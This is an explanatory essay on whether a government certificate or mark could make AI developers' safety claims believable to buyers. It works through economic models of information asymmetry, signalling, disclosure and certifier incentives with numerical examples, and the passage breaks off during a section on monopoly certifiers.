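# Government endorsement of AI developers: can a state mark make safety claims believable?

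## What problem is a government mark meant to solve?

A government mark for AI developers is a certificate, label, licence or other visible sign of official approval that a public body gives to an AI company or one of its products. It is meant for people who cannot examine the company themselves. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, regularly publish safety claims about what their systems can do, how the systems behave and how the company manages its risks. Many also say that they put the public's interest first. A hospital that buys such a system, or a pension fund that buys the developer's shares, has little means of checking either kind of claim. When one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not, economists call it an information asymmetry, and their theory of how it affects markets began with the example of used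 cars.

### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, pointed out that when buyers cannot tell lemons (bad cars) from good cars, both must sell at the same price. That price is much better for owners of lemons than for owners of good cars, so some owners of good cars don't sell. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

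In his numerical version, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it 50% more, so a car worth 1.2 to its owner is worth 1.8 to a buyer. Every car should therefore be sold. But if buyers know only the average quality, which is 1 when all the cars are on offer, they will pay up to 1.5. At that price the owners of the best quarter of the cars won't sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars still on offer and the price buyers will pay.

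| Price on offer | Quality of cars for sale | Average quality | Value of that average to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0 to 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 1.13 | 0 to 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 0 to 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 0.63 | 0 to 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Each round takes a quarter off the price, and the process stops only at zero. At any price *p*, the average quality for sale is *p*/2, which a buyer values at three quarters of *p*, so nobody buys. Akerlof put the lost gain from trade at an average of half a unit per car. He also argued that the harm from dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

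Even with uninformed buyers, the car market would not collapse if buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners do. AI systems sell in enormous numbers, so the model, read literally, is a poor forecast for AI. But the incentive it describes still applies. When buyers judge by the average, a developer that spends heavily on safety improves the whole industry's reputation and collects only a small part of the return. Buyers also make mistakes in both directions. In an experiment with AI systems of hidden quality, *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) found that people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common.

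The same arithmetic shows what a mark could do. Suppose an honest inspector puts a sticker on every car of quality 1 or better. The cars with stickers average 1.5, which is worth 2.25 to a buyer, and no owner would ask for more than 2, so all of them sell. A single threshold is enough if it is set in the right place. The market for cars without stickers still unravels as before. This result assumes that the inspector can measure quality and reports it truthfully, and that buyers understand where the threshold is.

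### Goods that buyers can never judge

The buyer of a used car eventually learns how good it is. Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the standard examples. Clothes are a search good, which the buyer can judge by inspection before paying. Wine is an experience good, which the buyer can judge after drinking it. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The term covers two different cases. In one, the owner of a broken car sees that it runs again but does not know whether it needed the new part. In the other, the buyer of organic vegetables or dolphin-friendly tuna knows what she wants but never learns whether she got it.

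An AI system has qualities of all these kinds. Anyone can find out in a few minutes whether it writes passable French. A firm learns over some months whether it gives sound advice on contracts. No single user can see whether it treats one group of job applicants worse than another, because that shows only as a pattern across many cases. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the basic case for certifying AI, adds a further category, "Potemkin" attributes, which outsiders cannot identify without inside information. These include how thoroughly a company tested a system before release and how secure the system is.

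Most frontier safety claims are at this far end, because experience reveals very little about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a careful developer's system has one chance in a thousand of causing a serious accident in a given year, and a careless developer's system has one chance in fifty. Both will very probably have a clean record at the end of the year, although one is twenty times as dangerous as the other. And while the owner of a used car that is a lemon knows it is one, a developer may sincerely not know whether its own safety claim is true. In that case an examiner has to find out whether the claim is true, not just pass on what the developer already knows.

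Sellers of credence goods do take advantage of buyers. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's family member, and an official American survey's estimate that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Competition may not prevent this. In the model in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), a competitive market has no equilibrium free of fraud.

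Dulleck and colleagues tested the possible remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Making sellers liable, so that they had to supply a quality sufficient for the customer's need, made a crucial difference. Letting customers verify which quality they had received made little difference, as did letting sellers build a reputation. A mark that attests only which tests a developer ran may therefore do little, since a buyer who doesn't know which tests the system needed is in much the same position as a customer who could verify the quality received but didn't know which quality was needed. The experiment is limited as evidence for lawsuits, because its rules made it impossible for a liable seller to supply too little, and a court that acts after a disaster is a much weaker safeguard.

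### Why saying so is not enough

A careful developer can't convince people that it is careful just by saying so. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates the problem with a job applicant, Sally, whose ability is either high or low. The employer wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an easy one if it is low. Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job whatever her ability, and at most 1 from the easy one. She will therefore say that her ability is high whether or not it is, and the employer, knowing this, learns nothing from her claim.

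An AI developer is in Sally's position. Careful and careless companies both gain if customers believe they are careful, and either can publish the same page of commitments after a few hours of a writer's work. The result is pooling, where buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones. This happens even if buyers don't think everyone is lying, because a liar would make the same commitments.

Farrell and Rabin thought that talk can sometimes be informative. If the less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so she can be believed. When interests overlap only partly, vague statements can still convey some information. By this reasoning, a customer should believe a developer that says "this model is poor at arithmetic, use the other one", at least if the developer earns as much from either model. Flattering claims are harder to believe because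 every developer would like to make them.

A careful company can set itself apart by doing something that a careless one would find too expensive to copy. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's economics prize, credits Michael Spence with showing that informed sellers may take costly, observable actions for this reason. Akerlof listed other remedies, including guarantees, brand names, and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. But guarantees and brands work badly for credence goods. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) notes that warranties are uncommon for professional services because customers have trouble judging the quality even afterwards. Brands have a similar problem, because they become credible through customers' experience, which reveals little about the quality of credence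 goods. The remaining option is to have a third party check the quality.

### Kinds of mark and kinds of claim

People use the words for official approval loosely, but the differences between them matter. *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, the former world association of accreditation bodies, quotes an international standard that defines certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". The ENERGY STAR label on an efficient refrigerator is a familiar example.

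In accreditation in the strict sense, a separate body, often government-appointed, approves the certifiers and testers. *Why accredited providers are the right choice* (2022), from UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, describes accreditation as a judgement of technical competence. For example, accreditation of a laboratory that analyses patients' blood means that the laboratory has been judged competent to do the work, not that a particular result is right. In AI policy, "accreditation" often refers more loosely to a government's approval of a developer, which is closer to certification.

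A licence, such as a barber's, is legal permission to trade. Dranove and Jin observe that licensing is based on inputs, such as training and staffing, rather than on the quality of the haircut. An endorsement is official approval that need not rest on any stated test. A bootmaker who advertises a contract with the army has this kind of endorsement. The army presumably found the boots good enough for the price, but a hiker cannot look up the standard they met.

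Cihon and colleagues distinguish the certifier, who grants the mark, from the assessor, who examines the system, and these may be different organizations. For example, a government agency might certify a company's AI system after a private consulting firm has assessed it. A customer who sees the agency's seal may well assume that government officials examined the system themselves.

Safety claims also differ in how they can be checked. "This model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent" is about a product, and an examiner can at least try it on a sample of requests. "We test every model before release, and our safety team can stop a launch" is about a company's practices, so checking it requires documents, interviews and visits. "We put the public first" is about intent, meaning whether the company would choose the public's interest when that costs it money. Cihon and colleagues write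 that moral character is "not readily testable" in schemes that certify individuals, and a company's character is hardly easier to test.

None of these claims proves the others. A company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model because the procedures were wrong. It can also sell a safe model only because accidents are bad for business. Judging a mark therefore means asking what it certifies, what buyers think it certifies, and what the certifier could know. For ENERGY STAR, the three answers nearly match. The label certifies energy efficiency, most shoppers understand it that way (a few may think it means the machine is well built), and the certifier can check efficiency with a meter. But if a certificate says that an AI developer keeps proper records of its tests, customers could easily think the government is vouching for the system's safety.

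### Who would use better information

Consumers could choose a different product, or keep the one they have away from their medical records and bank accounts. Firms have more at stake and more ways to respond. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to the adoption of AI by large companies, and reports that some AI suppliers have kept up their sales by promising to cover customers' losses without limit. The paper values an investment in AI as *E(X)* − *λσ(X)*, the expected return minus the spread of possible outcomes multiplied by the firm's dislike of risk (*λ*). If a project has an expected return of 10 and a spread of 6, and *λ* is 1, the firm values it at 4. If reliable information narrows the spread to 2, the value doubles to 8 with no change in the AI system. The information may instead be unfavourable, in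 which case the firm can decide not to invest and keep its money.

Public purchasers could write a standard into their contracts. They buy for schools, hospitals and police forces, so their mistakes affect people who had no say in the purchase. Insurers could set premiums by risk. Investors could value developers partly by their risk of a scandal or ruinous lawsuit, and move capital towards those with less risk.

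A mark is less able to help bystanders, who buy nothing but could be hurt as badly as any customer by a serious accident or a criminal with a capable model. The formula leaves them out, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, because it calculates the firm's own expected return and includes harm to others only if someone adds it. Removing the information asymmetry would not by itself fix this, because a perfectly informed buyer may still prefer a cheap system that endangers strangers. Bystanders could use better information to vote, sue or press for rules. A mark helps them chiefly when a law, a court or a large purchaser attaches consequences to it.

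### The case for certification, and for a public certifier

Cihon and colleagues start from two problems that outsiders face: choosing a good supplier and then checking that it keeps its word. Certification can help with both, because it gives outsiders information from inside the company, and because a company that can get credit for good conduct has more reason to practise it. Their evidence comes from older schemes such as ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Studies found that certified companies were more likely to have the relevant practices, and that companies with those practices performed better. Greener companies may simply be more likely to apply, but a mark that identifies good companies is still informative to buyers, whether or not it improved those companies.

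A certification scheme can fail because its certificates are inaccurate or because what they certify does not serve the scheme's purpose. To guard against inaccurate certificates, Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessment by independent assessors who gather their own evidence rather than relying only on the applicant's documents. Failing should have serious consequences for the applicant, but the assessment should not be so burdensome that good companies stay away.

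One reason for the certifier to be a public body is that a tax-funded agency loses no income when it refuses an applicant. A private certifier usually depends on fees from the companies it examines, so each refusal puts income at risk. Cihon and colleagues saw this danger in a Danish labelling scheme in which a single organisation, funded by certification fees, was to set the criteria, review the applications and carry out the audits. Another reason is that the state can compel companies to provide access and information, whereas a voluntary certifier sees only what the applicant agrees to show. Dranove and Jin mention health boards that inspect restaurants on site, and carmakers that must report fuel economy to a federal agency. Without such powers, an examination of attributes that only insiders can observe may be worthless.

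The last advantage is that governments can publicise a mark widely, which matters because a mark that nobody knows changes no purchases. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, held up ENERGY STAR as a model in *Market Development* (2024), citing the some 1,700 manufacturers and 1,200 retailers that take part. It argued that certification could help create a market for trustworthy AI.

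These reasons are good but not decisive. The forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, a private body, began testing electrical devices for a fee in 1894, so fees need not corrupt a certifier. NTIA left open whether governments or private bodies should run AI certification, and named legitimacy and credibility as a major challenge. The more widely a mark is recognized, the more people will be misled by a false pass, a mark given to a seller that does not meet the standard. Akerlof also warned that institutions that arise to deal with uncertain quality tend to concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own". Economists have long disputed whether licensing protects customers from bad sellers or established sellers from new ones, and a public mark that AI developers needed to sell their products would be open to the same suspicion.

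## When should a certificate change a buyer's mind?

Even an honest certifier will sometimes give its mark to a company that doesn't deserve it, but a buyer can still learn from the mark in two ways. The certifier's inspection or testing provides hard information. The company's decision to apply provides soft information, since a company that expects to fail may not think an application worth the money. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the test result alone should change the buyer's estimate that the company deserves the mark.

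### What the test adds

Suppose half of all developers are careful, half are careless, and all of them apply for a certificate. The test passes 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones. Out of 200 developers, 90 careful ones and 30 careless ones pass. Careful developers therefore hold 90 of the 120 certificates, so a buyer who sees a certificate should raise her estimate of the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to 75%.

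If the test instead passes 80% of careless developers, careful ones hold 90 of 170 certificates, and the buyer's confidence that a certified developer is careful should rise only to about 53%. In both cases the certifier can truthfully advertise that its test passes 90% of careful developers. The buyer also needs to know what share of careless ones pass, which the certificate doesn't show.

In general, if *p* is the share of applicants that are careful, *a_H* the pass rate of careful applicants and *a_L* the pass rate of careless ones, then

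P(careful, given a pass) = *p*·*a_H* / (*p*·*a_H* + (1 − *p*)·*a_L*)

A pass multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by *a_H*/*a_L*, which is 3 for the strict test and 1.125 for the lax one. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) defines good news using ratios of this kind. One piece of news is more favourable than another if it gives the buyer a higher opinion of quality whatever she thought beforehand, and news that is equally likely at every quality is neutral. By this definition, a pass is good news whenever careful companies pass more often than careless ones, and a certificate that every applicant gets is neutral. The buyer's final belief also depends on her initial one. If only one applicant in ten is careful, a pass on the strict test raises her belief that the developer is careful from 10% to 25%.

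Whether a 75% chance that the developer is careful is enough depends on what the buyer stands to lose. A hospital that would gain 30 from a careful developer's system and lose 70 from a careless one's should buy only if the developer is more than 70% likely to be careful. Only the strict test's certificate would change its decision. A buyer already willing to buy at 50% would still buy after a pass on either test, so only a fail could change her mind. If she could see the fails, her estimate should drop to 12.5% after a fail on the strict test and to 33% after a fail on the lax one.

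A harder test makes a pass more convincing, but fewer developers pass it. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*, by Gill and Sgroi, describes this trade-off. If a very tough test passes 45% of careful developers and 5% of careless ones, a pass raises a buyer's belief that the developer is careful from 50% to 90%. But more than half of careful developers fail, so a buyer who avoids everyone without a certificate will turn away many good systems.

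A single pass mark also gives a buyer limited help in choosing between two suppliers. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) considers a buyer who wants the better of two products and learns only whether each one reaches a threshold. If both take the same test, the best test is one that half of products pass. The buyer still picks the worse product a quarter of the time, because half the time both products get the same result and she has to guess. The error rate falls to a sixth if one product takes a test that a third of products pass and the other takes one that two thirds pass. A single test with three equally common grades would also give an error rate of a sixth, since two products would get the same grade only a third of the time.

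### What the decision to apply adds

Now suppose that applying costs *F*, counting the fee, staff time and any delay to the product, and that the mark earns its holder a premium *V* in higher prices or extra sales. The certifier keeps failures secret, so a company that fails loses only *F*. It is worth applying if the chance of passing multiplied by *V* is at least *F*. Only careful developers will therefore apply when

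*a_L*·*V* < *F* ≤ *a_H*·*V*

If *V* is 100 and the test is the strict one, separation requires a cost between 30 and 90. Suppose the cost is 60. A careful developer can expect to earn 90 from applying, before subtracting the cost, and a careless one only 30, so only careful developers apply. A buyer who sees the mark should then be 100% confident that the developer is careful, although the test by itself would have justified only 75% confidence.

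A pass on the lax test proves little, but the test can still separate careful companies from careless ones, though only if the cost is between 80 and 90. At 79 some careless companies will apply as well, and at 91 nobody will.

The premium depends on what buyers think the mark tells them. Suppose they value a careful developer's system at 110 more than a careless one's. If only the 100 careful developers apply and 90 pass, the unmarked group consists of 100 careless developers and 10 careful ones. The mark then raises a buyer's estimate of the chance that a developer is careful from 1 in 11 to certainty, which is worth ten elevenths of 110, or 100. That matches the *V* assumed above, so the buyers' beliefs and the sellers' behaviour support each other. If everyone took the lax test, a developer with a mark would have a 53% chance of being careful and one without would have a 33% chance, so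 the mark would earn only about 22. If buyers think a mark means nothing, no company will pay to get one, and nothing will correct that belief.

### Spence's condition

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the idea that a costly action can identify good sellers, using education as its example. Able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1. An employer can't see ability but can see education, and an amount *y* of education costs a less able worker *y* and an able one *y*/2, in effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y** of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers get no education if 1 > 2 − *y**, and able workers get *y** if 2 − *y**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y** is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then identify able workers by their education, even if it taught them nothing useful.

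This works only because education costs able workers less, which Spence called the critical assumption. A certificate can meet that assumption even if everyone pays the same fee, because developers who fail more often pay more for each mark they obtain. The average cost of a mark is *F*/*a*, the fee divided by the pass rate. At a fee of 60, a mark on the strict test costs a careful developer 67 on average and a careless one 200, so a premium of 100 attracts only the careful one. On the lax test the averages are 67 and 75, so both will apply. If careful and careless developers pass equally often, no fee will separate them.

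The application itself can also cost a careless developer more, since it may have to produce from nothing the records that a careful developer already has. If applying costs the careful developer 40 and the careless one 100, even the lax test separates them at a premium of 100. It therefore makes sense for a certifier to ask for things a careful company would have anyway, provided they are hard to fake.

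Signalling can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, any required education level *y** between 1 and 2 identifies able workers equally well, and a higher one only adds to their costs. If half of the workers are less able, everyone would be better off without signalling, because each worker would earn the average of 1.5, and able workers who get educated end up with less than that after subtracting the cost of their education. A certifier should therefore make real burdens, such as paperwork and delay, no heavier than needed to deter careless companies. A fee is less wasteful because someone else gets the money.

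### Free tests, rich applicants and second attempts

If applying is free, any company with a chance of passing will apply. The buyer learns only what the test reveals, and her belief goes back to 75% or 53%. A government that waives the fee to help small companies gives up the soft information, unless applying is burdensome in some other way. A fee that only successful applicants pay has the same effect as no fee, as long as it is below *V*, because failing costs nothing. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2023) found that a revenue-maximising certifier always charges sellers for disclosing the score to the market, but doesn't necessarily charge them for the test. The fees that earn a certifier the most may therefore do little to discourage careless applicants.

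If the premium is very large, careless companies will apply, much as they would if the test were free. When *V* is 10,000, applying for the strict test must cost between 3,000 and 9,000 to deter careless companies but not careful ones, and a cost of 60 deters nobody. A frontier developer that expected a mark to bring in a billion dollars would apply even if it were careless, unless applying cost more than 300 million. Charging every company the same fee can even favour large companies over careful ones. At a cost of 60, a careful start-up that would earn 50 from the mark stays out because its expected gain is only 45, while a careless giant applies. Fees in proportion to *V* would solve this, but the certifier would need to know what the mark was worth to each company.

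If failures are kept secret, companies can also try again. A developer can fix the fault before reapplying, which is what a certifier should want, or it can reapply unchanged and hope for better luck. If the results are independent, a careless developer that takes the strict test up to five times has an 83% chance of passing at least once. A cost that deters the first attempt would also deter later ones, so retries do the most damage when applying costs little.

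Self-selection also requires companies to know how careful they are. If every developer thinks it has an even chance of being careful, each expects to pass the strict test 60% of the time, and either all of them apply or none do. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who don't know the quality of what they are selling and can pay for a test, then decide whether to disclose the result. Simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and a planner acting for society could improve the outcome by raising the standard. An AI developer probably knows how much it has spent on safety but may not know whether its model is dangerous. If it doesn't, buyers can infer something about its effort from its decision to apply, but very little about the model.

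Careless developers are sometimes keener than careful ones to apply for a certificate. In the hiring model in *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020), some able workers skip the costly signal because well-informed employers recognise their ability anyway. A careful developer whose customers are banks with their own testing teams may likewise not need a certificate, while a careless one may want it badly to qualify for public contracts. If half of the careful developers stay out and every careless one takes the lax test, only 36% of the marked developers are careful. A buyer who understood this would think less of a developer for having the mark.

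The table shows how much the chance that a marked developer is careful depends on which developers apply for the mark, assuming half of all developers are careful.

| Who applies | Strict test (30% of careless pass) | Lax test (80% of careless pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Only careful developers | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone, once | 75% | 53% |
| Everyone, up to five times | 55% | 50% |
| All careless developers and half of the careful ones, once | 60% | 36% |

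Publishing failures can restore the soft information. Suppose that applying is free but a published failure costs the company *L* in lost business. A company then expects to gain *a*·*V* − (1 − *a*)·*L* from applying. With the strict test, a premium of 100 and a loss of 50, a careful developer can expect to gain 85 and a careless one to lose 5, so only the careful one applies. For rich companies, this works better than a fee, because a company with more to gain from a mark usually has more to lose from a public failure. With the lax test, the loss would have to be more than four times the premium to deter a careless developer, who would fail only one time in five.

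Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, ran laboratory markets in which two competing sellers could pay for a certificate and hide a bad result. The sellers bought accurate certificates too often, which suggests that a fee may discourage fewer weak applicants than the theory predicts. They also earned more when the certificates were noisy, although the theory predicts the opposite for risk-neutral buyers. This was partly because noise made similar products look different, which softened price competition. An industry may therefore welcome a mark that gives buyers little information.

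### What the absence of a mark tells buyers

If only careful developers apply for the strict test, a developer without a mark has a 9% chance of being careful. A stronger claim is that buyers should assume the worst of any seller that stays silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie about it, but may say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to give the exact number, even if he has no competitors.

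Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that a free certificate states it exactly. If nobody had a certificate, buyers would pay for the average quality of 50, so every seller above 50 would get one. The rest would then average 25, so every seller above 25 would get one, and so on until only the worst seller had no certificate. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI safety, there would be little need for a law forcing companies to apply.

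But the argument works only if buyers can check claims at almost no cost. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which a seller can guarantee, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. "Our model is safe" is more like the boast. A certifier can make part of it checkable, but the cost of certification stops the unravelling early. If the certificate in the example costs 30, a seller of quality 60 who buys one is left with 30, which is also the average quality of sellers from 0 to 60. Everyone below 60 therefore stays silent, including many sellers who are far from the worst. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody buys a certificate, so buyers learn nothing from a seller's silence.

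The buyer must also notice when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom assumed that she can, and considered what happens if she can take in only some of his data. In that case he reports the most favourable items, and she should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one he showed her. A customer might read a developer's safety report in the same way, provided she knows how many tests were run. If it gives five results from twenty similar tests, the other fifteen are probably no better than the weakest of the five.

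Many people are less suspicious than this. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. Buyers of credence goods lack that feedback, so they have little chance to learn to be more skeptical.

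Sellers can take advantage of this. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product may have an undesirable feature, and finds that disclosure becomes less likely as the share of consumers unaware of that possibility grows. The same happens in the example with qualities from 0 to 100 if half of the buyers overlook a missing certificate and pay 50 regardless. A silent seller then earns 33 on average, so every seller with quality below 33 stays silent even though the certificate is free. Most buyers would be in this position with a new mark for AI developers. They could infer little from its absence until they knew that the mark existed and that the developer could easily have applied for it.

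### Who should pay for the certificate

Buyers can commission an examination themselves, as a hospital might before it installs an AI system. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, compared certification paid for by the buyer with certification paid for by the seller. They found that it acts as a signal when the seller pays, so a missing certificate counts against the product, but as an inspection when the buyer pays. A buyer who doesn't order an inspection learns nothing from the lack of one.

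In an example that fits their model, a good product is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 55 to make, while a poor one is worth 20 and costs nothing to make. A quarter of sellers have the good product, so the average product is worth 40 to the buyer. Without certification, buyers won't pay more than that, and sellers of the good product can't cover their costs.

If sellers pay, a certifier with no competitors charges 45, which is the whole profit on a good product. Sellers of good products get a certificate and sell at 100, while the others don't apply and sell at 20. Every product is sold, and the buyer always knows what she is getting.

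If buyers pay, the certifier charges 20 per inspection. Sellers of the good product ask for 60, and so do a third of the sellers of the poor one. A buyer who sees that price is equally likely to be looking at a good or a poor product, and she orders an inspection two thirds of the time. If the inspection shows that the product is poor, she doesn't buy it, although she would have been willing to pay 20 for it. The certifier sets its fee to make the odds even, because buyers will pay most for an inspection when they are most unsure. If certifying costs it nothing, it still earns only 6.7 per seller on the market, compared with 11.3 when sellers pay.

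Stahl and Strausz concluded that seller-paid certification is better when transparency benefits society, and that regulators needn't impose it because certifiers prefer it anyway. Their model assumes an honest certifier, which is a large assumption when the certifier's income comes from the companies it judges. It also assumes a perfect test. An earlier version of the work, *Who Should Pay for Certification?* (Stahl and Strausz, 2010), notes that the fee must be low enough for good sellers and high enough to deter the others. With a perfect test, any positive fee is high enough. But if the test passed 80% of poor products, a seller of one could expect to gain 64 from applying, before the fee, and a fee of 45 would no longer deter him.

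A public certifier might set a lower fee than a monopolist would. In the example, the monopolist's fee leaves the seller of a good product with nothing and the seller of a poor one with 20, so a company able to choose between them would make the poor one. A lower fee would leave some reward for quality. Stahl and Strausz also found that buyer-paid certification can be better for society if a subsidy brings its price below cost, so their case for making sellers pay is weaker where the state subsidizes certification.

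Stiftung Warentest, a state-subsidised German organisation, tests consumer products without taking applications from their makers. It used to order products from the makers, but it now buys them off the shelf because, according to Stahl and Strausz, it found that producers had manipulated the items they supplied. Since companies don't apply under such a scheme, buyers can't infer anything from a decision to apply, and a company can't avoid a bad result by staying away.

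### Conditions for a mark to inform

A certificate gives buyers good reason to change their minds to the extent that:

- Careless companies pass less often than careful ones. A wide gap is best, although a well-set fee or the publication of failures can make use of a narrow one. If both pass equally often, neither will help.
- Buyers have a rough idea of both pass rates, and of how common careless companies are among the applicants.
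- Companies know how careful they are, and careful ones want the mark at least as much as careless ones do.
- Failing costs a company a lot compared with what the mark would earn it, whether in fees, delay or bad publicity, but a careful company still finds it worth applying.
- The certifier limits repeat attempts or publishes them.
- The change in a buyer's belief is large enough to affect what she does.

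A missing mark counts against a company only if buyers also know that the mark exists, notice that the company lacks it, and have reason to think that a careful company could easily have got it.

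## When does a certifier have reason to tell the truth?

The calculations so far assume that the certifier is honest. But a certifier has its own aims, such as earning income, avoiding trouble or helping an industry grow. These aims affect how much of its findings it publishes and whether what it publishes is true. Even a certifier that never lies can leave buyers with almost no information about what it found.

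### Accurate marks that inform nobody

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that has no competitors and wants to earn as much as it can. In a class of markets, it earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. This minimum is so low that every seller passes except the very worst, as Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) explain in *Coarse Grades*.

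Suppose again that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, that sellers know their own quality, and that buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. Testing costs the certifier nothing. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is 25. Sellers above 50 then apply, and the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller on the market. If it instead gives the same mark to everyone above 1, a marked product is worth 50.5 on average and an unmarked one 0.5. Every seller above 1 will pay up to 50 to avoid looking like one of the worst, so the certifier earns nearly 50 per seller. Every mark is accurate, but buyers still pay about 50 for almost everything, as they would with no certifier.

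Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, the seller of a product of quality 100 gets 50.5 for it and pays 50 for the mark, keeping 0.5. A rival that published exact scores for a fee of 20 would leave him with 80. Once the best sellers switch to the rival, the average quality of products with the first mark falls, which gives the next best sellers a reason to switch too.

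Only a government can issue its official mark, so competition from other certifiers won't correct a very low standard. Companies may want the mark only because they are afraid of being the one company without it, so their eagerness doesn't show that the mark is informative.

### Why a well-meaning certifier may withhold its scores

A certifier that only wants to inform the public may also publish less than it knows. Harbaugh and Rasmusen gave their certifier this aim and assumed that applying is voluntary and takes time and trouble. As in the earlier example of costly certificates, exact scores then discourage middling sellers from applying. If applying costs the equivalent of 40, everyone below 80 stays unmarked, including a seller of quality 60. With a pass mark at 50, that seller applies because he shares a grade with much better sellers. A marked product is worth 75, which leaves him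 35 after the cost, compared with 25 if he stays out.

The table shows how far buyers' estimates are typically off (the root-mean-square error) when applying costs 40.

| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 29 |
| Exact scores | Sellers above 80 | 21 |
| A pass at 50 | Sellers above 50 | 14 |
| A pass at 40, exact scores from 80 | Sellers above 40 | 10 |

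Harbaugh and Rasmusen proved that under these conditions the most informative scheme is either a plain pass or a pass with exact scores for only the top sellers, never exact grades for all. A school uses the second scheme when it names its best students and gives the rest the same diploma. Existing labels fit this pattern. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels in richer countries, only 5 gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory labels did. The voluntary ENERGY STAR label shows only that an appliance met a standard, but the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost. Five mandatory labels is a small sample, and governments may be more willing to mandate labels for things that are easy to measure.

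Issuing a pass without publishing scores is therefore no evidence that a certifier has bad motives. A profit-seeking monopolist and a public-spirited certifier both do it, but they set different standards for passing. But a government that can compel developers to be examined doesn't need to attract applicants, so it has less justification for withholding the scores.

The argument also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. Harbaugh and Rasmusen say their model does not suit cases in which one failure determines the grade, such as a test for hazardous chemicals. Much of AI safety is like this, since good record-keeping doesn't make up for a model that will help someone build a weapon.

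### Why a monopolist tests too little

In both of these models, sellers know exactly how good their products are, but an AI developer may not. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) studies a monopoly certifier that can both draw out what sellers know (soft information) and test their products (hard information). The paper finds that the certifier draws out everything the sellers know but tests less than would be best for society.

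In the running example, a product is either good or poor, and a seller knows only the chance, θ, that hers is good. Across sellers, θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Buyers who are unsure buy the wrong amount, so a product with chance θ brings in only θ². A seller with θ = 1/2 therefore earns 1/4. If a test first revealed whether her product was good, she would earn 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1/2.

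The certifier can make money without testing anything. It offers a certificate with no content at every price from 0 to 1 and publishes what each seller paid. Buyers take a payment of 0.81 to mean that the seller's chance is 0.9, so she can sell her product for 0.81. A less confident seller could also pay 0.81 and sell for 0.81, but she would gain nothing because the certificate costs as much as it brings in. Sellers are therefore willing to be truthful, and they strictly prefer to be if there is a small chance of a real test that rises with the price.

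| What the certifier provides | Total value created | Certifier's profit |
|---|---|---|
| One empty certificate at one price | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Empty certificates at many prices | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A full test for every seller | 1/2 | 0 |

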